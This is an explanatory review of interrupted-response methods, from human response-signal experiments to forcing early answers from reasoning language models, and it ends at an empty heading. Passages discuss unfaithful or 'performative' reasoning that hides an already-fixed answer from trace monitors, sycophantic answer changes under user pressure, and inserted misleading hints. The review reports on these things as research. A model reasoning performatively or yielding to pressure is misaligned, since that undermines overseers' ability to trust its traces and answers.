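# Measuring when a model's decision forms: interrupted-response methods from psychology applied to model reasoning

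## Why interrupt a decision, in people and in models

Interrupted-response methods measure how a decision develops by demanding an answer at a time the experimenter chooses. Psychologists devised them for people. A participant sees a stimulus, hears a tone a fraction of a second to a few seconds later, and must answer at once. Over many trials, the share of correct answers at each delay shows how much the participants had worked out by then. Since 2023, researchers have done something similar with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They stop the reasoning at a chosen point, demand an answer, and compare it with the correct answer or with the one the model gives after reasoning to the end.

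Researchers interrupt decisions, in both people and models, to find out when the information behind an answer becomes available and when further processing stops affecting the answer. These two moments can be far apart, since someone may lean towards the right answer long before settling on it.

### The trouble with reaction time

The older measure is reaction time, which Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), in *Modern Mental Chronometry*, define as the interval from the onset of a test stimulus to the response. A person who answers after 600 milliseconds needed at most 600 milliseconds to decide, but reaction time also depends on when the person chooses to answer. Some participants wait until they are nearly sure, others answer on a hunch, and the same person may do both within an hour. Answering sooner reduces accuracy. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff, and Heitz (2014),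 in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews evidence of it in insects, rodents and monkeys as well as people.

Suppose participants take 500 milliseconds over one kind of question and get 90% right, and take 600 milliseconds over another and get 95% right. These averages don't show whether the second kind needs more processing or participants took more care with it. Heitz points out that the same task can produce anything from very fast answers at chance accuracy to slow answers at the participant's best accuracy, depending on how much evidence the participant waits for. The usual instruction, to be both fast and accurate, doesn't specify how much evidence to wait for. Heitz recalls Edwards's 1961 complaint that a computer given such contradictory instructions would reject the problem as insoluble.

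The difficulty remains when accuracy is high. Kent, Guest and colleagues (2014) note in *Stochastic accumulation of feature information in perception and memory* that when errors are rare, a large difference in reaction time can accompany a difference in accuracy too small to detect even in a big sample. People may therefore have been more careful in one condition than in another even when the scores are equal.

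Averages can also hide a mixture of two kinds of response. In 1966 Ollman proposed that people under time pressure either guess at once or complete the decision. Average accuracy would then rise smoothly with average time, although no single decision passed through a half-finished state.

### Taking the choice of moment away from the participant

To fix this, the experimenter sets the time of the answer. In the deadline procedure, participants know the time limit in advance. In the response-signal procedure, they must answer immediately when an unpredictable signal occurs. Plotting accuracy against the processing time allowed gives a speed-accuracy curve. Meyer and colleagues observe that an ordinary reaction-time condition supplies only one point on this curve. The curve typically stays at chance until some moment (the onset), then rises at some rate and levels off at a final accuracy (the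 asymptote).

A 2007 experiment by Heitz and Engle illustrates the value of measuring accuracy at several deadlines. Participants with high or low working-memory capacity, roughly the ability to hold information in mind while using it, had to report the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH within 200 to 700 milliseconds. When the surrounding letters conflicted with the middle one, as in this example, both groups started near chance and appeared to reach the same final accuracy, but the low-capacity group improved more slowly as the deadlines lengthened. A single average per group could not have shown whether the low-capacity group improved more slowly, had a lower maximum accuracy, or responded more cautiously.

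Woodworth plotted speed against accuracy in 1899, but for arm movements rather than choices. *A century later*, a retrospective on that work, credits Woodworth with an early model of how people control rapid aiming. Henmon extended the analysis to choices in 1911 by asking people which of two lines was longer and sorting the answers by reaction time, but the participants still chose when to respond. In 1967, Schouten and Bekker used a sound to tell people when to respond, a technique they called forced reaction time. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, reports that the technique produced error rates from chance down to 3%, a far wider range than people show when they choose when to respond.

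Reed's 1973 experiment tested Ollman's theory that responses are a mixture of instant guesses and finished decisions, using the disappearance of the stimulus as the signal to respond. If that mixture fully explained the link between time and accuracy, preventing the instant guesses should have removed it. According to Heitz, the link remained. That result favours partial information, meaning knowledge that makes an interrupted answer more accurate than chance before the decision is complete, although later work showed that the question was harder to settle than it had seemed.

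Meyer and colleagues trace the response-signal procedure to Schouten and Bekker, while Heitz traces it to Reed. They probably differ because Schouten and Bekker could hold the delay fixed for a whole block of trials (Dambacher and Hubner, *Investigating the speed-accuracy trade-off*), so their participants could learn when the signal would come. If the signal must be unpredictable by definition, Reed has the better claim to having introduced the procedure.

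Wickelgren argued in 1977 that psychologists should collect entire curves instead of single reaction times, because the initial delay, the rise and the ceiling might each reflect a separate mental process. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* argues that his programme lost momentum because the curves differed in shape between experiments, since reaction time also includes attention, memory and movement planning. This objection is fair for curves plotted against reaction time but weaker for experiments that impose the delay. Kent and colleagues describe such experiments as widely used throughout cognitive psychology.

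### How a reasoning model writes, and how to stop it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers train reasoning models to write a long stretch of working, called the trace, before the final answer. A special token called the end-of-thinking marker separates the two, and the model writes its answer after the marker appears. The model normally generates this marker itself, but an experimenter who controls the text can insert it earlier.

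To force an answer from a model, the experimenter copies the trace up to a chosen token, the cut point, appends the end-of-thinking marker and usually a few words that lead into an answer, and lets the model continue. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this every 512 tokens on mathematics problems, without altering the original trace. They allowed at most 48 tokens for the answer and took the most probable token at each step. With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can read the model's answer probabilities without having it write anything. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. This gives a graded value at each cut point, whereas a written answer is only right or wrong. In both cases, the quantity of interest is availability, the probability that the forced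 answer at a cut point is the target answer. The target can be either the correct answer or the one the full trace ends with.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure to research on language models as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether written reasoning leads to the answer or only accompanies a conclusion already fixed, which they called post-hoc reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant that reasoned because the prompt told it to think step by step. For each question in eight multiple-choice test sets, they drew 100 samples of reasoning. They cut each sample off before the first sentence and after every sentence, asked for the answer each time, and counted how often it matched the answer given after the complete reasoning.

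The results varied widely across test sets. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and two sets from the ARC collection, all of which contain school science questions. More frequent changes did not always mean larger gains in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers changed more than on any other set except AQuA.

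Arithmetic partly explains the low figure for school science. On the easier ARC set, the model scored 96% both with and without reasoning. Two sets of answers that are each 96% correct must agree on at least 92% of the questions, whatever the reasoning does. So any claim that a model decided early needs to be reported with the no-reasoning baseline, which is the accuracy of answers demanded before the model writes any reasoning. A high match between answers at the first cut and final answers may mean only that the questions were easy for that model.

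Within the same month, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the measure to reasoning that splits a question into subquestions and answers each separately. It found that the model then needed more of the text before it consistently gave its final answer. Most work has since moved to reasoning models, whose traces can be much longer. Lanham and colleagues' samples averaged four sentences, so a curve has only about five points. Zhou and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per trace, and about two in five traces from their smallest model were unfinished at that limit.

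### What depends on the timing

One practical reason to interrupt a model is to save computation, because whatever it generates after its answer stops changing is wasted. Boppana and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to stop the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was sufficiently confident of the answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy while saving 68% of the tokens on general-knowledge questions and 50% on hard science questions. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, so the figure for hard questions is especially uncertain. Early stopping looks less promising as a way to improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even a rule with access to the correct answers, stopping every trace at its best checkpoint, would add only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter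 model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

The timing of a decision also matters for oversight. Developers hope to catch faulty or harmful reasoning by reading traces, or by having a second model read them. That works less well if the answer is fixed early but the rest of the trace reads as though it were still open. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with a second model's judgement of whether the trace so far had reached an answer. On the general-knowledge questions, the forced answers were accurate long before the second model could identify an answer in the trace. On the hard science questions, the two improved more closely in step, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

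When a model forced to answer at the start of its reasoning is already accurate, the reasoning that follows has been called performative. Forced answers alone don't fully support that label. A student who knows the capital of Australia can still check it, and might change the answer if the check failed. An accurate forced answer at the start shows that the answer was available, but not that the model was committed to it, meaning that further reasoning would no longer change it. To test for commitment, the researcher has to let the reasoning continue and see what answer it reaches.

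### How interrupting a model differs from interrupting a person

A researcher can interrupt a model's reasoning to get an answer, then return to the same point and let the reasoning continue without the interruption. This is impossible with a human participant. A person gives one answer per trial, the interruption ends the trial, and the person can't be returned to an earlier state to see what would have happened without the signal. A psychologist therefore builds the curve from many trials, each contributing one point, and has to assume that the interrupted trials resemble the uninterrupted ones.

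A trace is text, so feeding part of it back to the same model restores the state the model was in at that point, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The experimenter can cut one trace at twenty places, force an answer at each, and compare those answers with the original ending. The experimenter can also sample free continuations from any cut point, in which the model finishes its reasoning and then answers. Zhou and colleagues drew four from each of 379 cut points. The share of continuations from a cut point that end in the target answer estimates the expected outcome, which is the probability that the model will end with that answer if it keeps reasoning from there.

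In exact replay, if the software always picks the most probable token, a continuation from any point on a trace reproduces the original ending. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proves this and concludes that an unchanged answer under such replay is no evidence of early commitment. Free continuations therefore need random sampling, which the original trace normally used too.

Time is also measured differently in people and in models. A person's reaction time includes the time to see the stimulus, notice the signal and move a finger. For a model, time is measured in tokens, which can be counted exactly, don't depend on hardware speed and involve no movement. But token counts are an imperfect measure of processing, because one stretch of 512 tokens may contain a long calculation and another a restatement of the question. The words that prompt the answer are also tokens, so the model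 does some further computation between the interruption and the answer, as Boppana and colleagues acknowledge.

People are easier to interrupt than models in one respect, because they can practise answering on a signal until it becomes routine. A model that has learned to finish its reasoning may respond poorly when that reasoning is cut off partway, so a wrong forced answer may reflect the interruption more than missing information. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be one reason forced answers did worse, relative to probes, in their smaller models.

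### Which models and which questions

The method requires the raw reasoning tokens and the ability to make the model resume from an edited text. Models whose weights anyone can download meet both conditions. Outside researchers can't run the experiment on a service that returns only an answer or a summary of the reasoning, although the company running the service could do so internally. Boppana and colleagues therefore used DeepSeek-R1, smaller models derived from it, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, while Zhou and colleagues used six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments don't show whether the timings hold for the strongest closed models.

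A few test sets recur. They differ in how far guessing gets a model, and so in where a speed-accuracy curve can start:

- MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The answer is a number or expression, so a blind guess almost never succeeds.
- GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each.
- MMLU draws four-option questions, largely from exams, across 57 subjects from the sciences to the humanities. Many need recall more than working out.
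- MMLU-Redux is a re-checked selection of 5,700 MMLU questions with known errors marked; Boppana and colleagues kept 5,280 of them.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%.

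## Deciding what the measurement should detect

Studies of interrupted reasoning use "decided" for at least four findings: the model can already produce the right answer, its final answer can be predicted, its answer has stopped changing, or its answer would survive a challenge. Each finding needs its own kind of observation, and a trace can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. For example, a model that gives the correct answer when forced to respond a quarter of the way through its trace meets the first description, but its answer may still change later.

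### Four meanings of "decided"

The least demanding claim is that the model can produce the correct answer at the point where its reasoning is cut off. Testing this only requires forcing an answer at each cut and checking whether it is correct, as in response-signal experiments with people. *Drop the Act* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, places commitment at the first cut where the forced answer is correct and calls every later step performative. Under that rule, a model counts as having decided at its first correct answer, even if its answers at the next ten cuts are wrong.

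Something similar happens in simple arithmetic. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct 100 addition problems with two- and four-digit numbers. The model got 98% right before writing any reasoning. When forced to answer two-thirds of the way through its own traces, it got only 17% right, but it got 95% right once the reasoning was complete. A trace that adds column by column contains many partial results, and Dalton suggests that these may pull a forced answer away from the total even when the model still has the information it needs.

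Predicting the final answer is a different task, because the target is whatever answer the model will give, right or wrong. A second model that reads the trace may predict that answer by solving the question itself, so Boppana and colleagues let theirs reply "N/A" when the trace did not yet indicate an answer.

Methods that use free continuations don't need an outside predictor. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a trace, regenerates the rest and checks whether the original answer returns, which happens more often when that answer was correct. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) used continuations from successive cuts to estimate the probability of every possible final answer for sixteen open models. They kept all the probabilities because a single uncertainty score can't distinguish a trace likely to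 end in 12 from one equally likely to end in 18.

A trace's ending can be predictable before the model has an answer available. Dalton's traces ended in the correct total on 97 of the 100 problems, so predicting a correct ending at the two-thirds mark would nearly always have been right, although most answers forced at that point were wrong.

The researcher needs forced answers at the cut and at every later cut to find out whether the answer has stopped changing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dates the decision to the last change in the forced answers. For Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after the last change. These results don't fully support the paper's title, because an answer that never changed might still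 have changed if a later check had failed.

The timing also varies between tasks. *Settle* (2026) reports that 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500 reached an early correct answer that stayed correct at every later readout, typically about a fifth of the way through. On Dalton's longer additions, with four- and six-digit numbers, at most 18.8% of answers were correct and stable by the halfway point. A stable answer can also be wrong, and *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks for the checkpoint at which a wrong answer about an image takes the lead and keeps it.

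A researcher with the complete trace can see that the answer never changed again, but someone deciding whether to stop the model knows only that it hasn't changed lately. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured how much accuracy is lost by stopping on that more limited evidence. Qwen3-1.7B worked on 387 questions, nearly all school-level word problems, until four forced answers in a row agreed. Vitenko then compared several ways of proceeding from the same text. Returning the repeated answer scored 39.5%, while letting the model finish its reasoning scored 53.2%. Much of that difference came from how Vitenko obtained the answer, since closing the reasoning and letting the model write a normal answer scored 49.4%, about four points lower than letting it finish.

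Even a complete trace shows only one way the reasoning could have gone. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for commitment. They count a model as committed at a given cut in the trace only if the same answer's probability, estimated from fresh continuations, meets a chosen threshold at that cut and every later one.

To learn whether an answer would survive a challenge, the researcher adds one to the trace, lets the model continue, and compares the endings with those of unchallenged continuations. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses this design and leaves the reasoning open so that the model can recover. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring an inserted error, correcting it, and following it to a wrong answer.

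Some challenge tests stop the model before it can recover. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that most increased a model's confidence in its answer. On traces from a 2025 mathematics competition, they changed a fifth of the numbers before or after that sentence and then forced an answer. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed the earlier numbers and 95% when they changed the later ones. The two conditions also differed in how much intact text the model could read. When the later numbers were changed, it could still read the intact text before the boundary, but when the earlier ones were changed, it saw only the damaged text up to that point. And because they forced the answer at once, the model had no chance to notice and correct the errors.

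### Why an accurate forecast has no predictable direction

Zhou and colleagues work out how the answer available now relates to the answer the model will end with. They call availability "commitment" and the expected outcome "verdict", and the target for both is the correct answer. At cut point t, aₜ is the availability and eₜ is the expected outcome. If Y is 1 when the trace ends correctly and 0 otherwise, eₜ is the average of Y over all the ways the model might continue from t.

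Suppose the next paragraph can go one of two ways, with equal probability. After one version, 80% of continuations end correctly, and after the other, 20% do. Before the model writes the paragraph, the expected outcome must be 50%, the average of the two. It will certainly move by 30 points, but nobody can tell from the trace so far whether it will rise or fall, and the average movement is zero. The same reasoning works for any number of possible paragraphs, each weighted by its probability:

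eₜ = E[eₜ₊₁ | the trace up to t]

Here E[… | …] means the average of the first item, given the second. A quantity with this property is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. An accurate forecast has this property because it would already have taken into account any sign in the trace that it was about to rise.

An accurate forecast can stay constant whether further reasoning helps or harms, because it already accounts for the effect of that reasoning. A forecast that stays at 90% for a thousand tokens therefore doesn't show that the model could have done without them. Similarly, a train's predicted arrival time may stay the same throughout a journey, but the train still has to keep moving to arrive.

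The result holds only if the way of continuing, including the sampling settings and the token limit, stays the same and the forecast uses the whole trace so far. A probe that uses only the model's current activations may miss earlier information. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a clue is right 80% of the time, so a forecaster who has just seen a favourable clue gives an 80% chance of success. If the forecaster then forgets the clue, the best remaining estimate falls to 50%, which anyone who knew about the forgetting could have predicted.

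Probes trained to predict final correctness moved predictably. A second network forecast their movements about as well as it forecast those of a probe for availability. The results did not show whether this predictability came from missing information or estimation error, so predictable movement in a probe is poor evidence about the true expected outcome.

### The gap between stopping and carrying on

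Availability can move in a predictable direction. It tends to rise while a model works through a calculation it can do, and it could fall if the model were about to talk itself out of a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between availability and the expected outcome equals the expected change still to come. The argument assumes that when the trace ends, the answer available at that moment is the final answer. It then takes three steps:

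1. Between cut point t and the end of the trace, availability changes from aₜ to Y, a total change of Y − aₜ.
2. Averaged over all possible continuations, Y equals eₜ by definition, while aₜ stays the same because it describes the present.
3. The expected total change is therefore eₜ − aₜ.

In symbols:

eₜ − aₜ = E[the sum of all later changes in availability | the trace up to t]

Reversing the sign gives the value of stopping. The model's chance of being right is aₜ if it stops at t and eₜ if it continues, so stopping changes its accuracy by aₜ − eₜ.

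Zhou and colleagues' example has two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending correctly. An answer given now would be right 75% of the time in trace A and 25% of the time in trace B. The same amount of further reasoning is therefore expected to lower accuracy by 25 percentage points in A and raise it by 25 points in B. A probe that perfectly forecast final correctness would read 50% for both, so it could not distinguish them. Following the forecast over time would not help either, because it could stay at 50% in both traces until the final step revealed the result.

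A gap of zero doesn't prove commitment either, because later reasoning may correct some wrong answers and change an equal number of right answers to wrong ones, leaving average accuracy the same. Researchers measuring commitment have to track the answers themselves as well as accuracy.

The gap also leaves out how much computation further thinking takes. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) sets out the usual economic rule of continuing only while the expected improvement is worth the extra thinking. Stopping can therefore be sensible even when continuing would raise accuracy a little.

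The assumption that a forced answer at the end of the trace matches the model's final answer can fail. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which a user pressed Qwen3-32B to change its mind and the model gave a wrong answer after its reasoning had reached the right one. In about 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable one just before the model wrote its answer, so a forced answer read from the letter probabilities would have been correct. The gap would then include this mismatch as well as the effect of reasoning. Researchers can check for the problem by forcing answers at the ends of complete traces and comparing them with the answers the model gave.

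### Measuring the gap with fresh continuations

Estimating the gap requires a forced answer and free continuations from the same cut point. Zhou and colleagues collected both for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. For every trace that gave a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens, they returned to the first checkpoint where it did so, regardless of how the trace ended. This produced 379 points. From each point they sampled four continuations, using the original sampling settings and the remaining token limit.

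The forced answer was correct at all 379 points, and 96.4% of the continuations ended correctly, so continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). The model kept the right answer in all four continuations at 348 points, and at 13 it lost the answer in two or more. But four continuations are too few to establish commitment at any one point, because a model with a 10% chance of losing the answer in each continuation would still keep it in all four about two-thirds of the time.

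The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 cut points whose original traces had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% at the other cut points. Studying only traces known to have gone wrong would have given an estimated loss of about 52 percentage points, so it was important to choose the cut points without looking at the endings.

The answer was already correct at every cut point, so continuing could only preserve or lower accuracy. The 3.6-point loss therefore doesn't mean that further reasoning harms this model overall. Many of Vitenko's settled answers were wrong, so further reasoning could correct them, and continuing raised accuracy there. Anyone estimating the effect of more reasoning has to state which cut points the estimate covers.

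Researchers also have to state how they treat unfinished continuations. In an earlier test from the same 12 points, Zhou and colleagues found that 16% of continuations ended correctly, but 76% ran out of tokens before answering and were counted as wrong. When they later kept to the original token limit and forced an answer from unfinished continuations, 50% were correct. The expected outcome therefore depends on the token limit and the scoring rule.

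### When the forced answer changes and the outcome doesn't

Zhou and colleagues then tried to make the model abandon its correct answers. They drew 96 of the 379 points at random and inserted a sentence, written as if it were the model's own reasoning, stating that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. At 60 points they used the wrong answer the model had given most often on that problem. At another 30, where the correct answer was a whole number, they added one to it. They dropped the remaining six because neither method supplied a wrong answer.

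When forced to answer immediately after the hint, the model was correct at 32.2% of the 90 points and repeated the suggested wrong answer at 64.4%. When it continued reasoning instead, 93.6% of continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. This difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. Only 5.0% of continuations after the hint ended with the suggested answer.

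The hint changed whether stopping would have helped. Before the hint, stopping would have raised accuracy by 5.6 points, because every forced answer was right but only 94.4% of continuations were. After it, stopping would have lowered accuracy by 61.4 points. A stopping rule based only on the current answer could have returned a wrong answer when continuing would have helped most, while a forecast of final correctness would barely have changed after the hint.

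Expressing doubt without suggesting another answer had little effect. In this test, a sentence inserted at each of the 96 points said that an earlier step was wrong and that the model would redo the solution. Forced answers were still correct at 91.7% of the points, and 95.8% of continuations ended correctly. The misleading hint probably worked mainly by placing a specific wrong answer just before the model was made to answer.

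A forced answer can therefore change while the eventual decision stays the same. A challenge test that forces an answer straight after the challenge, as Scalena and colleagues' test did, may record a temporary disturbance as a change of mind. The experiment doesn't reveal whether the model held on to its earlier conclusion or solved the problem again, because the endings look the same. The hint was crude and the model small, so a more plausible argument or a different model might give another result.

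### Matching the question to the quantity

The table lists what a researcher needs to measure for each question. The correct answer is the target unless the table states otherwise.

| Research question | Quantity needed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model give the right answer now? | Availability, alongside the no-reasoning baseline | Force an answer at the cut and compare it with the correct one |
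| Does the model already give the answer this trace ends with? | Availability, with the trace's final answer as target | Force an answer at the cut and compare it with the ending |
| Which answer will the model probably end with? | Expected outcome for each possible answer | Sample free continuations from the cut and count their answers |
| Would stopping here gain or lose accuracy? | Availability minus expected outcome | Force an answer and sample free continuations from the same cut |
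| Did the answer stop changing in this trace? | The series of forced answers from the cut to the end | Force an answer at every later cut |
| Is the model committed to its current answer? | Expected outcome, with the current answer as target, at this cut and later ones | Sample free continuations and check that nearly all end with that answer |
| Would the eventual answer survive a challenge? | Expected outcome with and without the challenge | Sample free continuations from both versions of the trace |
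| Does a challenge change the answer the model would give at once? | Availability with and without the challenge | Force an answer from both versions of the trace |

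## Choosing when to interrupt, and whether to announce it

Once researchers know what they want to measure, they have to choose where to interrupt and whether to give warning. Psychologists have tried interrupting both with and without warning. People who know how long they have may approach a task differently from people who don't, and a limit stated in a prompt may change a model's reasoning too.

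### Controlling when people answer

In a response-signal experiment, the experimenter picks a set of lags, the delays between the stimulus and the signal. A computer mixes the lags at random across trials. When the signal comes, participants have to answer within a short window, usually a few hundred milliseconds. They get feedback if they answer too early or too late.

The response window can be long or short. Kumar, Rakitin and colleagues, in *The Response-Signal Method Reveals Age-Related Changes in Object Working Memory*, showed people an abstract shape for between 125 and 2,000 ms and asked whether it matched one of two shapes they had just memorised. Participants answered during the 500 ms after the shape disappeared. An experiment in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* allowed only 240 ms, and participants earned a penny for each answer inside the window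 and another penny if it was correct.

In a deadline experiment, the time limit usually stays the same for a whole block of trials, and participants can answer at any time before it expires. Heitz advises measuring ordinary reaction times first and choosing deadlines that cover slightly more than their range. Very short deadlines encourage guessing, and very long ones have no effect. The blocks should also come in random order so that the effect of practice isn't confused with the effect of extra time.

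Movement researchers often fix when people respond and vary when the information arrives. In *Trajectory control in targeted force impulses. V. Gradual specification of response amplitude* (1988), six people produced a brief burst of force in time with the last of a series of regular tones. A visual target showed how strong the burst should be. It appeared at a random moment up to 400 ms before the last tone, so the time available to prepare the response varied.

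A later version of this forced-response procedure uses reaching movements. Participants start to reach on the fourth of four tones, and on a few trials no target appears, which discourages them from waiting for it. They could typically aim accurately about 130 ms after the target appeared, but when they could choose when to start, they took about 210 ms to begin moving. An ordinary reaction time can therefore include a delay after the movement is ready.

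### What unpredictability buys

Many theories of decision-making assume that people gather evidence until it reaches a set amount, called the bound, and then answer. Someone who knows that a deadline is short can lower the bound before the trial begins. Accuracy at 400 ms and 700 ms deadlines would then reflect two different ways of deciding rather than two stages of one decision. When the lag before the response signal varies randomly from trial to trial, participants can't prepare for a particular lag, so they should start every trial in the same state. Any difference in accuracy between lags should come from the extra processing time.

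People can adapt drastically to time pressure they know about. Swensson (1972), in *The elusive tradeoff*, paid seven volunteers to judge which way a nearly square rectangle was tilted, charged them for every millisecond they took, and varied the reward for a correct answer. When the reward was low, all seven discovered that they could earn more by guessing. Some pressed the same key every time, some alternated, and some gave the answer that would have been right on the previous trial. The average length of an unbroken run of guesses ranged from 77 to 239 trials across the volunteers, excluding sessions that were all guesses.

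When the signal is unpredictable, participants may finish deciding before it comes and then have to hold back their answer. Heitz adds that the experimenter can't be sure which bound people use in this unusual situation. Meyer and colleagues introduced a variant, reaction-time titration, that avoids some of these problems. Participants answer whenever they are ready, but on some trials a signal comes first and they must answer immediately. They therefore begin each trial as they would an ordinary one, though they need training to respond quickly to the rarer signal.

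### Deadlines and signals compared

Dambacher and Hubner tested both procedures on the same people. Students saw a digit for 165 ms and judged whether it was odd or even. Distracting characters appeared on both sides of the digit, either neutral symbols, as in ##4##, or digits that called for the opposite answer, as in 88388. In the deadline session, students had to answer before a tone that came 375 to 750 ms after the digit appeared. In the signal session, the tone came after 75 to 450 ms and students had 300 ms to respond to it, so the time limits for answering were the same in both sessions.

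The first experiment, with 26 students, announced the timing in both sessions and kept it constant within each block. The second mixed the signals at random but left the deadlines predictable, as most laboratories do. The third repeated the second but paid participants for correct, timely answers. After exclusions, the second had 19 participants and the third had 20.

In all three experiments, the conflicting digits made people slower and less accurate under deadlines, even at the longest time limit. At the longest signal lag, they had no reliable effect on either measure. Dambacher and Hubner attribute this difference to the wait for the signal. For example, an easy judgement might take 350 ms and a hard one 420 ms. With a 750 ms deadline, people answer as soon as they finish, so their response times differ by 70 ms. If they have to wait for a tone at 450 ms, they finish both judgements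 before it sounds, so they answer equally late and equally accurately.

High accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why the effect disappeared with signals. In the first two experiments, accuracy reached almost 99% with signals but only 93 to 94% with deadlines. Payment in the third experiment raised the best accuracy under deadlines to 96.6%, close to the 97.6% with signals, yet the conflicting digits still hurt performance under deadlines. Signals revealed the effect of difficulty at shorter lags, so an experiment with only long lags could wrongly suggest that two tasks take equally long.

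Listening for the tone also seems to have interfered with the judgement. With neutral symbols, people needed 12 to 25 ms longer to reach the same accuracy under signals than under deadlines. Signals also led to more mistimed answers, about 9% when the lags were unpredictable, compared with about 1% for deadlines. Late answers were common at short lags and premature ones at long lags, so discarding mistimed answers removes different kinds of answer at different points on the curve.

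Deadlines had a different weakness. They limited how long people could take but didn't control how much of that time they used. In the first experiment, participants with 750 ms available answered after about 450 ms on average, although waiting would have made them more accurate. Performance pay also had a larger effect under deadlines than under signals. Calculated with the third experiment's payment rule, average earnings under deadlines rose from 6,969 points without performance pay to 8,425 with it. Under signals they rose from 6,980 to 7,194, which could be due to chance.

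It's less clear that knowing the time changes the speed-accuracy curve itself. Dambacher and Hubner cite a 2008 study by Miller, Sproesser and Ulrich in which people were slower and more accurate with unpredictable signals than with constant ones, but both sets of results lay on the same curve. Brain imaging suggests a larger difference. A region involved in preparing movements was more active under tight deadlines than loose ones, but less active at short signal lags than at long ones. Unpredictable signals are still safer for tracking how information builds up, because participants have less room to change strategy. Deadlines suit research on the best performance people can achieve in a given time.

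### Hidden stops and announced budgets

With a language model, the experimenter can let the model write a whole trace under an ordinary prompt and choose the cut points afterwards. This avoids both a signal that competes for attention and a delay between reaching an answer and giving it. The cuts can follow a regular schedule instead of a random order, because they are made after the trace is finished and can't influence it. This method is closer to titration than to the standard response-signal procedure, since the model ends its reasoning in the usual way unless the cut comes first.

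A token budget stated in the prompt is the counterpart of a deadline. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared a prompt that gave a token limit and asked for concise reasoning with one that mentioned no limit. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They stopped both reasoning traces for each question at the same length, between 512 and 16,384 tokens, and compared the answers. If a trace had already finished, they kept its own answer.

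Stating the limit in the prompt shortened typical traces by 12 to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens as the stated budget grew 32-fold, and 1.9% of traces stayed within the smallest budget. People adjust far more. Dambacher and Hubner's participants took roughly 50% longer when their deadline doubled.

Carlon and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the stated budget from the model's internal activations. With each budget weighted equally, their accuracy was above 90% at the end of the prompt, but it mostly fell to chance once reasoning began. The model had evidently encoded the number, but there was little sign that it kept using it while writing.

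Announcing the budget also didn't consistently improve accuracy at the same stopping point. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, it rose by 2.0 points at 512 tokens, but the differences at the three later stops were between −0.9 and +0.7 and could all be due to chance. A shorter trace is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its answer sooner, because it may just have stopped sooner.

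Asking the model to reason concisely and put a usable answer first did help. Carlon and colleagues tested this prompt in a further experiment on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight traces per question for each prompt. When they stopped the traces at 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5%, against 59.7% with the ordinary prompt, a gain of 3.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.6). At 2,048 tokens the gain was 1.0 point and could be chance. Telling the model exactly where the stop would come made no clear difference, which suggests that the request for an early answer mattered more than any stated token limit.

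Part of this gain came from traces finishing sooner. By 512 tokens, 31.9% of traces with the early-answer instruction had finished with the correct answer, compared with 18.2% of ordinary ones. But the instruction also changed the unfinished reasoning. In the 2,476 pairs where neither trace had finished, forced answers were 2.7 percentage points more accurate with the instruction (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0). Carlon and colleagues forced both sets of answers under the ordinary prompt, so the instruction could only have helped through the reasoning already written.

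### Finishing earlier and knowing earlier

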